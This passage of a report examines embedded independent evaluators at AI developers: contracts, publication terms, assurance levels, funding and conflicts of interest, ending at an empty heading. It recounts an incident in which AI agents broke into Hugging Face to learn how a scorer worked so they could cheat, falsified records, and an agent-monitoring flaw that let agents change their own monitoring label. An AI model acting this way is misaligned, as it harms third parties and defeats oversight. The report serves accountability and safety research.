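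Until evaluators can be present continuously, someone has to decide when they visit. If the developer decides case by case, it may invite them only when it expects good news. A fixed schedule removes that discretion but gives the company time to prepare. Visits can also follow a trigger, such as a jump in capability or the failure of a safeguard. This focuses effort where the risk has changed, but many triggers are visible only inside the company, so evaluators depend on the developer to report them. Unannounced visits give the best view of normal conditions but are difficult to arrange when visitors need vetting, supervision and special laptops. One recommended stopgap is regular visits of flexible length, with extra visits after serious incidents or major changes.

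### Terms, publication and escalation

The developer and the evaluator need to agree terms before the work begins. Charnock and colleagues want the contract to cover access, the handling of sensitive information, the evaluator's independence (including conflicts of interest) and legal protection. Legal protection could be a safe harbour, a promise not to sue over good-faith testing within the agreed scope. The idea of protecting evaluators predates embedding, and Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* lists stronger legal and technical protection for them among the points on which many speakers agreed at an October 2024 workshop.

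The agreed scope is difficult to get right because nobody can foresee every system that an evaluator will need to examine. An evaluator who follows an unexpected lead could fall outside the safe harbour, so the contract needs a quick procedure for extending access. Strict security rules can make a developer more willing to grant extensions, but rules that give the company too much control over the evaluator's notes undermine the independence of the assessment.

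When the work is finished, the public might learn nothing, or only that an assessment took place. They might also get a summary of the findings, or the findings with their supporting evidence. Secrecy makes developers more willing to take part, but it leaves outsiders unable to judge the result. If outsiders learn only that an assessment took place, they might even wrongly assume the company passed.

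Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least every quarter. The developer would have a narrow right to redact sensitive information, but could not redact a finding merely because it was unfavourable. The evaluator would state whether any redactions affected the conclusions. The developer would then publish a plan for the recommendations it accepted and its reasons for rejecting the others. Another option is an exit clause, which would let the developer block the findings as long as the public still learned the purpose and dates of the assessment. This might attract reluctant companies, but it would let them stop the evaluator from reporting the worst findings.

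A developer may also fail to act on a serious finding. Without an escalation procedure, the evaluator can do little more than repeat the concern. One proposal is to make a named senior employee accountable for the response and to pass serious or unresolved concerns to the board or a similar body. It also includes a route to the government for cases where these bodies have failed, although this could deter companies from taking part while participation is voluntary.

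These routes let the evaluator pass a concern to someone who might have the power to stop an activity, but they don't give the evaluator that power. Charnock and colleagues leave open how serious a concern must be before the evaluator can escalate it, and evaluators and developers are likely to disagree about this.

### What embedding costs

The most obvious worry is that an embedded evaluator may learn trade secrets by overhearing conversations or seeing how a company's engineers approach a problem, and redaction cannot remove that knowledge. Charnock and colleagues propose that the developer could log the evaluator's activity, prevent them from taking copies away, seat them apart from unrelated work and limit their permissions to those of the relevant staff. The contract could also impose a waiting period before the evaluator joins a competitor. In that respect, the evaluator might pose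 less of a risk than an ordinary employee, who may be free to join a competitor immediately.

Some of these remedies conflict with the purpose of embedding. An evaluator who sits apart from the rest of the company will overhear fewer secrets, but will also miss chance remarks that reveal problems nobody had thought to ask about. The authors hope broader assessments will uncover more "unknown unknowns", a hope that seems hard to reconcile with close supervision. They recognise the need for balance but do not say where it should lie.

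Legal exposure is harder to avoid. Once an outsider holds a damaging document, a court may order its disclosure. A US federal court made Capital One produce a security consultant's report on a data breach. The contract can require the evaluator to tell the developer about such a demand, where the law allows, and to seek confidential treatment. Developers can also insist on confidentiality agreements and a chance to correct factual errors. Charnock and colleagues concede that developers will still largely have to accept the risk, since an assessment that could never uncover anything embarrassing would provide no assurance. A voluntary system also puts the companies that take part at a disadvantage, because those that refuse keep their failings hidden.

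The other main burden is on people's time. The developer's engineers, lawyers and security staff have to vet the evaluators, supervise them and answer their questions. Much of this work resembles taking on a new employee, and standard contracts and a single liaison would reduce it. The burden on evaluators is probably greater, because few organisations are qualified and anyone working inside a company is unavailable for other testing. Computing can also be expensive. The AI-assisted analysis at OpenAI cost roughly $400,000 in API credits. The paper suggests that evaluators share methods, or accept smaller teams and shorter visits, which would make their work less thorough. It also predicts that growing demand will bring more people into the field.

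Charnock and colleagues conclude that the benefits substantially outweigh the risks. This is plausible because one evaluator found serious flaws at Anthropic in three weeks. But two placements provide little evidence about the drawbacks of a permanent arrangement.

### Auditing the whole company

Brundage and colleagues propose broader audits. An auditor would verify what a developer claims about safety and security, and compare its systems and practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The risks covered include misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft or sabotage, and social harms such as emotional dependence on AI. On-site work is one of several ways to give auditors the access they need.

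The authors want auditors to consider the whole company because a correct finding about one part can give a false impression of the rest. They call this an abstraction error. An auditor might confirm that the main product is well controlled but miss a riskier model that only employees use. A system that passed its tests may become dangerous when the company adds a tool or relaxes a filter. Components that are safe on their own may be unsafe together, and a secure public interface offers little protection if thieves can copy the model's weights from a poorly defended server.

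To avoid such errors, auditors would look at models and software, computing hardware, and governance together. For example, records of computing use might reveal a large training run that the company had not mentioned.

Since some audits justify more confidence than others, Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels:

| Level | Duration | Main access | What it can still miss | Estimated cost | Estimated readiness |
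|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Limited | Usually weeks, up to a few months | API access to several versions of a model, and some internal information | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 | Already possible |
| 2: Moderate | Months | Partial access to model internals, safety cases, decision records and staff across several teams | Problems outside the areas sampled; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
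| 3: High | Several years | Full access to all models, and authority to examine any system, process or decision | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4: Very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and short-notice inspections by several teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

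The costs and dates are rough estimates from January 2026, and the dates for the two highest levels assume heavy investment. The paper recommends level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At these two levels, auditors can find mistakes and careless practices, but they assume the company is not actively deceiving them. Level 3 can detect most concealment. Level 4 is meant to withstand even a determined and well-funded cheat. The paper takes this standard from arms control, on the grounds that an agreement between the United States and China might require it.

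The embedded assessments described above resemble level 3 of this scale in duration but are closer to level 2 in breadth. Although the evaluator is continuously present, they cover three areas and have to ask for anything further, so they lack level 3's authority to examine whatever seems relevant.

### Checking against a standard or following a lead

Auditors start with a criterion, such as that monitors cover at least 99% of internal agents' activity, and check whether the company meets it. If auditors apply the same criteria everywhere, readers can compare companies and a second auditor can repeat the work. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors could register their questions and measures in advance, which would stop them from adjusting either to suit the results. Each conclusion would hold only under stated conditions and would lapse if, for instance, the company changed the model.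 If a company refused access without adequate justification, the auditor would draw an adverse inference, as auditors do in other fields.

A criterion covers only what the people who wrote it thought of. OpenAI's figure of less than 0.1% unmonitored traffic would easily satisfy the 99% rule, but it did not reveal the cybersecurity tests that ran without the chain-of-thought monitors. An embedded evaluator can instead start from the system and ask how an agent might get around it, as METR's evaluator did with Anthropic's monitoring. The results then depend heavily on the evaluator's skill and choice of where to look. If the evaluator reports no problems, readers cannot easily tell whether there were none or the evaluator looked in the wrong places.

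The two approaches can overlap. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own methods and widen their inquiries when they find something unexpected, because a narrow scope lets a company meet its commitments in form but not in substance. They also note that frontier AI has no generally accepted criteria that are detailed enough, so for now auditors may have little to judge a company against beyond its own promises. Charnock and colleagues suggest that embedded evaluators could also check compliance with regulations and safety frameworks.

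Until better criteria exist, open-ended inquiry is probably more useful, and it can help produce those criteria. The flaw at Anthropic, for example, suggests a rule auditors could apply to every developer: an agent must not be able to change the label that determines whether the company monitors it.

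## Embedded evaluation so far at Anthropic and OpenAI

Evaluators had worked inside Anthropic and OpenAI before September 2026, when the two companies promised to make such access regular. The early visits lasted between six days and three weeks, and each had its own terms. The evaluators found a good deal, but what they could conclude depended heavily on the data the company gave them and what it let them publish.

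### Three weeks at Anthropic

David Rein, the METR evaluator who found the labelling flaw in Anthropic's monitoring, spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking part of the system that the company uses to monitor and secure its own AI agents. METR (2026), which announced the exercise in March, reported that Anthropic gave him substantial access to the systems and made staff available to answer his questions. He found several previously unknown weaknesses, some of which Anthropic had fixed by then. METR judged that none of them severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's Sabotage Risk Report for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes many of these safeguards.

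Anthropic received Rein's 26-page report, and only some of his METR colleagues could read a redacted version. The public had only a short announcement until May, when METR published more detailed findings as part of a larger exercise.

According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each developer in that larger exercise gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and shared non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, the company approved which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. METR plans to repeat the exercise periodically, whether or not anyone is about to release a model, so the exercise covers some of what pre-release tests miss.

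### Six days at OpenAI

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI invited three outside researchers to study how its agents had behaved. They were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was under contract to METR. OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit at the end of July. It invited them back twice in August, mainly because their drafts had raised questions about the data, and they spent six days at OpenAI in total (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

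The two sides agreed on seven questions in advance. Six resembled questions that METR had already proposed for investigations of this kind, such as how the agents reasoned and whether they tried to conceal their actions. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their misbehaviour. The agreed period began on 26 June, although almost all the data dated from 7 July or later. The scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation, its plans to prevent a repeat, and how the behaviour had arisen during training.

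On the first two visits, the researchers worked with about 285 transcripts, which record an agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI chose these by searching for signs of the intrusion, so an agent that took part without leaving such signs could have been missing. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for agents that used a particular message board. To check how complete this collection was, the researchers picked 100 messages from the board at random and tried to find the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Without a check like this, an evaluator has to trust that the company's sample is representative.

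The researchers found that about 1,200 agents had used the board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw. The test's creators estimate that this is impossible for 30–40% of the programs.

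Agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. Within hours, they worked out how to produce the correct answers, but they believed the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained them, which OpenAI's version of the test did not do. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

Of the 533 agents already established on the board when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in, though they realised it was outside their assigned task. Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to gather information that would help the others. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents falsified parts of the record, apparently only as small experiments. Someone testing one agent at a time would have been unlikely to see this kind of cooperation.

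The outside researchers could not query the main model involved. About 95% of the attacking agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI calls HPIM ("highly-persistent internal model"). OpenAI stated that it had deactivated and encrypted HPIM after the incident and that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant that the outside researchers could read what the model had done but not run experiments on it, such as giving it the same task with different instructions to see whether it still cheated.

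The researchers also had far too much material to read themselves because most transcripts were extremely long, so they delegated much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents produced well over a thousand pages, and some of their mistakes went unnoticed for a while. One missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two datasets. Using GPT-5.6 Sol was also awkward because about 5% of the attacking agents had run on it. The researchers did not notice it lying to them, but they were not confident they would have. The counts of agents and messages are therefore probably more reliable than the account of the agents' motives.

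OpenAI let the researchers describe the broad scope and terms of their work but could redact any other non-public information. The private report quoted more than 100 excerpts from the agents' chains of thought. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so the researchers paraphrased some of the rest. They said that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. According to Fortune, their analysis was 91 pages long, and the technical report OpenAI published the same day was 37.

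A separate exercise at OpenAI had stricter publication terms. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood examined the company's internal monitoring, with access to its code, its documentation and some of its technical staff. They were escorted on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the premises. They found several new weaknesses and gave OpenAI a 61-page report. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. The public received only a broad summary in October. OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose whether it had done so, so readers cannot tell whether the summary omits something important.

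### The September pledges

On 12 September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would examine models and training, verify that the company followed its safety practices and commitments, and report incidents. Amodei made the commitment without waiting for competitors and called on governments to require the same of other frontier developers.

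Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same pledge for his company that day. He also used the phrase "employee-like access", which Mikita Balesni, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, took to mean continuous access.

The phrase is ambiguous because employees of the same company can have very different access. A billing engineer, for example, may not be able to open the training code. METR's October proposal for assessing unreleased models gives a more precise standard, under which evaluators would ideally have the access to code and infrastructure that an employee studying similar questions would typically have.

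Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, also responded to Amodei's essay, supporting his call for a slowdown, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Supporting a slowdown does not commit a company to letting evaluators into its offices.

### Anthropic's agreement with METR

Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open. The day before the announcement, METR said publicly that it wanted private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about any redactions or limits on access.

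Under the agreement, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. Reuters, in a report carried by the Singaporean broadcaster CNA, describes this access as roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR can publish its findings on the company's risks, incidents and safety practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can question them publicly as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

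Two Reuters reports from the same day differ on how the agreement treats model architecture, the design of the neural network. The longer report lists architecture among the things off limits to METR, along with customer data and legally privileged information. The shorter one, also carried by CNA, instead lists "certain model architecture details" among the things Anthropic can redact.

The difference could matter if a company adopted a design that let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, because monitors that read the chain of thought would become less useful. An evaluator who could see the design but not describe it could still warn the public that monitoring had become weaker, while one who could not see the design might not notice.

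METR has the highest of three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing:

- Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- Those in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can publicly challenge.
- Those in the third tier have employee-like access and similar publication rights to the second.

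SecureBio is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights afterwards. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, and is in talks with others, including Hugging Face. These partnerships are at an early stage, so for now Anthropic's claim to have kept Amodei's promise depends on its agreement with METR.

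### What METR found in Anthropic's data

On 5 November, METR published the results of another investigation at Anthropic, which had begun before the September pledge. METR examined whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and how much of any acceleration was due to AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR worked on the investigation from 12 August to 29 October and had access to data on training and computing power, results from unreleased models, and interviews with staff.

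METR estimated that the models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate plausible. Part of the evidence was an index that Anthropic uses to combine the results of many benchmarks. On this index, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

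METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed, with great uncertainty, that about 80% of the acceleration came from using AI in research and development. On the simplest reading, if Anthropic is progressing at twice its old rate, it would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI's help.

METR's figure was higher than the speed-up of 1.7 times in the system card for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. Anthropic had finished training three of these between July and October. An evaluator with access only to public products could not have included the unreleased models.

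In informal polls, Anthropic staff estimated that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence because staff had put little effort into their answers, and because a company does not speed up by the same factor as its individual employees. METR also warned that the index might overstate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. And progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive than it is.

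The finding surprised at least some of the people closest to it. According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. When evaluators reach a conclusion they did not expect, that is some evidence of their independence.

METR also compared the section on automated research in Anthropic's August risk report with a private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low. But METR thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. It also concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic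 rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Cotra went further in her own comment. Based on her colleagues' findings and Anthropic's policy, she thought the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

Readers cannot check most of this because Anthropic, which had the right to redact any non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk. But much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic's researchers are unsure how to read it, so another expert might reach a different conclusion from the same data.

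Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information and might show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risk METR was worried about. The argument is reasonable, but it would also justify hiding the best evidence whenever an evaluator studies how fast a company is progressing.

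In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish also stressed that this work was separate from the embedded evaluators Anthropic had promised. The difference matters because the October agreement allows only narrow redactions. If METR repeats the study under those terms, Anthropic will have to show that evidence about its pace of research falls into one of the permitted categories before redacting it, which would be a good test of how narrow those categories are.

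### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Each will get access to some of the resources OpenAI's researchers use, depending on what its assessment needs. The aim was partly to "uncover failures we may not have anticipated", according to the announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards while models are in training or internal use.

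Apollo Research has the most detailed agreement. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and assess four claims:

1. Training did not give the models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
2. Strong tests and red-teaming do not cause them to attempt subversion.
3. The models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. If a model did reason about subversion, OpenAI could detect it.

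Apollo will publish one report on the first claim and another on the remaining three. The third claim depends on the fourth, because finding no misbehaviour is weak evidence if OpenAI could not have detected it.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what it learns by talking to OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report that it declined.

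METR will examine misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. It will receive a sample of snapshots from the run, along with records of the model's attempts at tasks and of the monitoring. Within those limits, METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments. OpenAI acknowledges that this scope is narrower than the survey of misalignment METR had proposed. The two have also agreed in principle on a broader assessment of monitoring, but have not settled its scope.

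Transluce, a research lab, will spend six weeks examining the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which OpenAI relies on when it argues that a model is safe. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Both sides intend to follow up with about eight weeks of work in early 2027, when Transluce would have access to more models and to information about how test results affect release decisions.

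Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. Its researchers will use its software to monitor training runs, find the causes of unwanted behaviour and improve alignment. They will share their findings mainly with OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some of them. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. That seems fair, since the stated purpose is mostly to help OpenAI improve its models rather than to assess them.

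| Arrangement | People and duration | What evaluators examine | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pledges by Amodei and Altman (12 September) | A team with ongoing access (Amodei) | Safety practices, incidents, models and training (Amodei), with employee-like access (both) | Evaluators report incidents (Amodei) |
| METR at Anthropic (15 October) | Six METR staff with office space and company hardware | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No prior approval; narrow redactions that METR can publicly question |
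| SecureBio at Anthropic | Review of one chapter | Chemical and biological weapons section of the August risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI (16 November) | Six people for four months | Whether models could subvert their developers' intentions undetected | Two reports, with confidential information redacted; employee statements need attestation or independent proof |
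| METR at OpenAI (16 November) | First phase covers one training run | Misaligned behaviour in that run | After OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI (16 November) | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in 2027 | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | No results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI (16 November) | Embedded interpretability researchers | Training runs and the causes of unwanted behaviour | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

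If they began when OpenAI announced the agreement, Transluce's six weeks would end in late December and Apollo's four months in March 2027. So it is too early to judge these arrangements by their results.

### Whether OpenAI's terms match its pledge

Critics mostly welcomed the choice of assessors but objected to the terms. Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI is doing this voluntarily with credible partners, but he considers the access "nothing like employee level". The assessments are short pilots, the assessors cannot read the company's internal Slack messages, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. He also points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, a task Amodei had listed as a main purpose of embedded evaluators.

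The policy advocate Nathan Calvin called METR's part extremely narrow because it focuses on misbehaviour in one large training run. He still considers the four collaborations reasonable, and thinks they would be a good first step if later assessments have broader scope and better access.

Contact with employees is one of the most important points of disagreement. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to staff. She values these conversations because employees can point out what evaluators have missed. Apollo can speak freely only to employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, according to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report carried by Boise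 State Public Radio. An employee therefore could not easily raise a concern about OpenAI through Apollo without the company's knowledge.

The Hugging Face investigation published the kind of remark that these rules could keep out of a report. The outside researchers spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, and reported that several of them said the models involved had tended to create unauthorised message boards since at least May. Under Apollo's terms, a similar remark could appear only if OpenAI attested to it or Apollo found independent proof. The rule may prevent an evaluator from publishing a misunderstanding or a rumour. But it also gives OpenAI time to prepare a response to a damaging remark, and an employee may say less if management will be asked to confirm it.

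Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that, in many cases, OpenAI can approve each member of an assessor's team. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo because of security risks, intellectual property or technical difficulty. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the article takes these terms from Apollo's announcement.

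Three former OpenAI safety researchers, who had worked closely on the Hugging Face investigation and had recently been dismissed, made the most serious criticism. They argued that the structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide whatever it wants, and they saw the announcement as a retreat from Altman's promise. Balesni recalled watching outside evaluators negotiate over small improvements in access during his last week at the company. He asked colleagues why the evaluators had to negotiate when Altman had promised them employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer. Tomek Korbak, who had been the technical contact for the outside investigators, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. The three have reason to be angry with OpenAI, but they also know better than most outsiders how it treats evaluators.

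OpenAI explains its terms by saying that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it designed its procedures with the assessors' input to balance deep access against security, confidentiality and the integrity of the assessments. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said that assessors would have access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. The company told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and seek official statements about what they have learned informally. It expects to deepen the relationships over time. OpenAI also says the agreements support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes independent assessment of safety controls. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge.

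These reasons could justify starting with a small pilot. Security concerns could also explain some restrictions, because an outsider with access to all of Slack would see much that is unrelated to safety. But they do not explain why none of the assessors is checking whether OpenAI keeps its own commitments, which would often require only the relevant records and interviews. Anthropic also offered METR broader terms a month earlier despite the lack of standards, although nobody outside the two organisations yet knows how well those terms work.

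OpenAI's publication terms for Apollo are clearly better than those it gave METR and Redwood for the monitoring exercise in the summer. Those two evaluators could not disclose that OpenAI had redacted anything. Apollo can explain how redactions weaken its conclusions and identify questions it could not assess, which would let readers see where OpenAI had limited the work, even if they could not see what it had withheld.

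## Who selects, pays and edits the evaluators

Every evaluator who has worked inside Anthropic or OpenAI needed the company's agreement, and the company can refuse next time. A developer can also influence evaluators by paying for their work, giving their firm other business, controlling what they publish, or hiring them later. An evaluator may face only some of these pressures. METR, for instance, takes no payment from developers but cannot examine their systems without their permission.

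Evaluators have tried to agree on common terms, which would make it harder for a developer to pick whoever asks for least. In September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, set out minimum conditions for embedded evaluation in an open letter. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed it, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The signatories want evaluators to control their own findings, have broad access to the developer and be protected from retaliation. They also want embedded evaluators to have no other significant commercial business with the developer, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports. The conditions are voluntary, so they will work only if credible evaluators refuse to accept less.

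### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on how selection and payment affect auditors comes from outside AI. In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting plants had to send the regulator a yearly audit of their emissions, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year randomised trial of 473 plants, about half of which kept this system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers then repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants, a step known as a back-check. In the second year, these auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

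Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust). The back-checks showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report a reading as compliant when it was not. The plants they audited also cut pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest cuts at the worst polluters. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

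Because the reforms came as a package, the trial cannot show how much each one contributed. Some would also be easier than others to apply to frontier AI:

| Feature in Gujarat | Use in frontier AI |
|---|---|
| Random assignment of auditors | Limited for now, because few organisations can assess any given risk. Someone other than the developer could still make the choice. |
| Fixed fee from a central fund | Carries over well, and does not depend on any technical standard. |
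| Back-checks by a second team | Possible for recorded evidence and repeatable tests. Harder for live systems, which may have changed by the time the second team arrives. |
| Extra pay for accuracy | Difficult, because there is rarely a correct answer to compare with. |

Gujarat also had a numerical pollution limit and a regulator that received every report and could shut a plant down. The plants presumably cut their emissions because they expected the regulator to act on more accurate readings. If AI developers face no similar consequences, better incentives for evaluators might make their reports more honest without changing what developers do.

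### Who chooses the evaluator

A developer that chooses its own evaluator can pick one it expects to be lenient, or one whose expertise is outside the company's weakest area. Even evaluators who weren't chosen for these reasons may be lenient, because they know they might not be invited back. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators understand their privileged access "comes at a cost".

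The obvious remedy is for someone other than the developer to choose the evaluator. *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, 2023) proposed a body that would set priorities for evaluations and delegate them to accredited evaluators. Developers and evaluators would both be members, so the body's independence would depend on how much say developers had over assignments. State licensing of auditors could also exclude unsuitable firms, but a developer might still be free to choose the most accommodating licensed auditor.

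Even strict inspection systems normally allow those being inspected some influence over who inspects them. Charnock and colleagues note that countries must consent to the individual inspectors whom the International Atomic Energy Agency sends to their nuclear sites, partly to protect industrial secrets. But a country that rejects an inspector must still deal with the same agency, while an AI developer that rejects an evaluator can currently use a different organisation or none at all.

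### Who pays

An evaluator paid by the developer has a reason to keep it happy, even if the developer never mentions the findings. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, described to CNBC (2026) the worry of an auditor who has published an unfavourable report: "Is my business going to dry up?"

METR relies on donations instead. It accepted no payment from OpenAI for investigating the Hugging Face attack. According to METR's *Why donate?*, it also cannot take donations from employees of frontier AI companies or donations made at their direction. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. The two figures are not directly comparable because donors may pay those commitments over several years, but METR can afford to turn down a developer's fee.

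Companies still give METR access and tokens, the units in which developers measure and charge for use of their models. METR's *Featured Research* acknowledges such support from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. In a disclosure quoted by NPR, METR said that free computing and its work with unreleased models "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". Computing can be expensive, as the bill for the Hugging Face analysis showed, so a financially independent evaluator would need a budget for it as well as for salaries.

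Anthropic is paying Accenture directly to work as an embedded evaluator. The company said this was necessary because the work is urgent and no settled funding system exists, but that money should eventually come from "pooled or government sources". Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* had proposed a pooled AI Assessment Fund, because philanthropy is unpredictable and too small for the whole field. Frontier AI companies would contribute to the fund, and the Frontier Model Forum would bring the founding members together and provide the first money.

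Pooling developers' fees would make an evaluator's pay depend less on any particular finding. An evaluator that criticised OpenAI would still receive money from a fund that OpenAI's competitors also supported. But the Frontier Model Forum is the developers' own association, and its members could together cut their contributions if they found evaluators too harsh. The fund would be safer if companies committed the money for several years and had no say in who received it.

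### Other business with the developer

Accenture was the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named, in mid-September, with its specialist AI business Faculty leading the work. The two companies already ran a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, and NPR reports that Accenture promotes Anthropic's tools to other companies. Both companies also expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. Their press releases about the evaluation did not address the potential conflict of interest.

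This arrangement appears to breach the Evaluator Forum's condition on commercial ties. The evaluation fee may matter little to a firm of Accenture's size, but a severe report could damage a much more valuable relationship and make Anthropic's products harder for Accenture to sell. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that independence and transparency are critical because evaluators are only useful if people trust their reports. The arrangement makes that trust harder to earn, even if Faculty's staff do the work carefully.

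Financial auditing had a similar problem. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the following year in an accounting scandal. The fees may not be why Andersen approved the accounts, but in 2002 Congress barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to companies they audit. An equivalent rule for AI would make Accenture choose between evaluating Anthropic and promoting Anthropic's products. The drawback is that the rule could exclude many large consultancies, which have staff that the small nonprofits lack but will want to do business with AI developers.

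### Who controls publication

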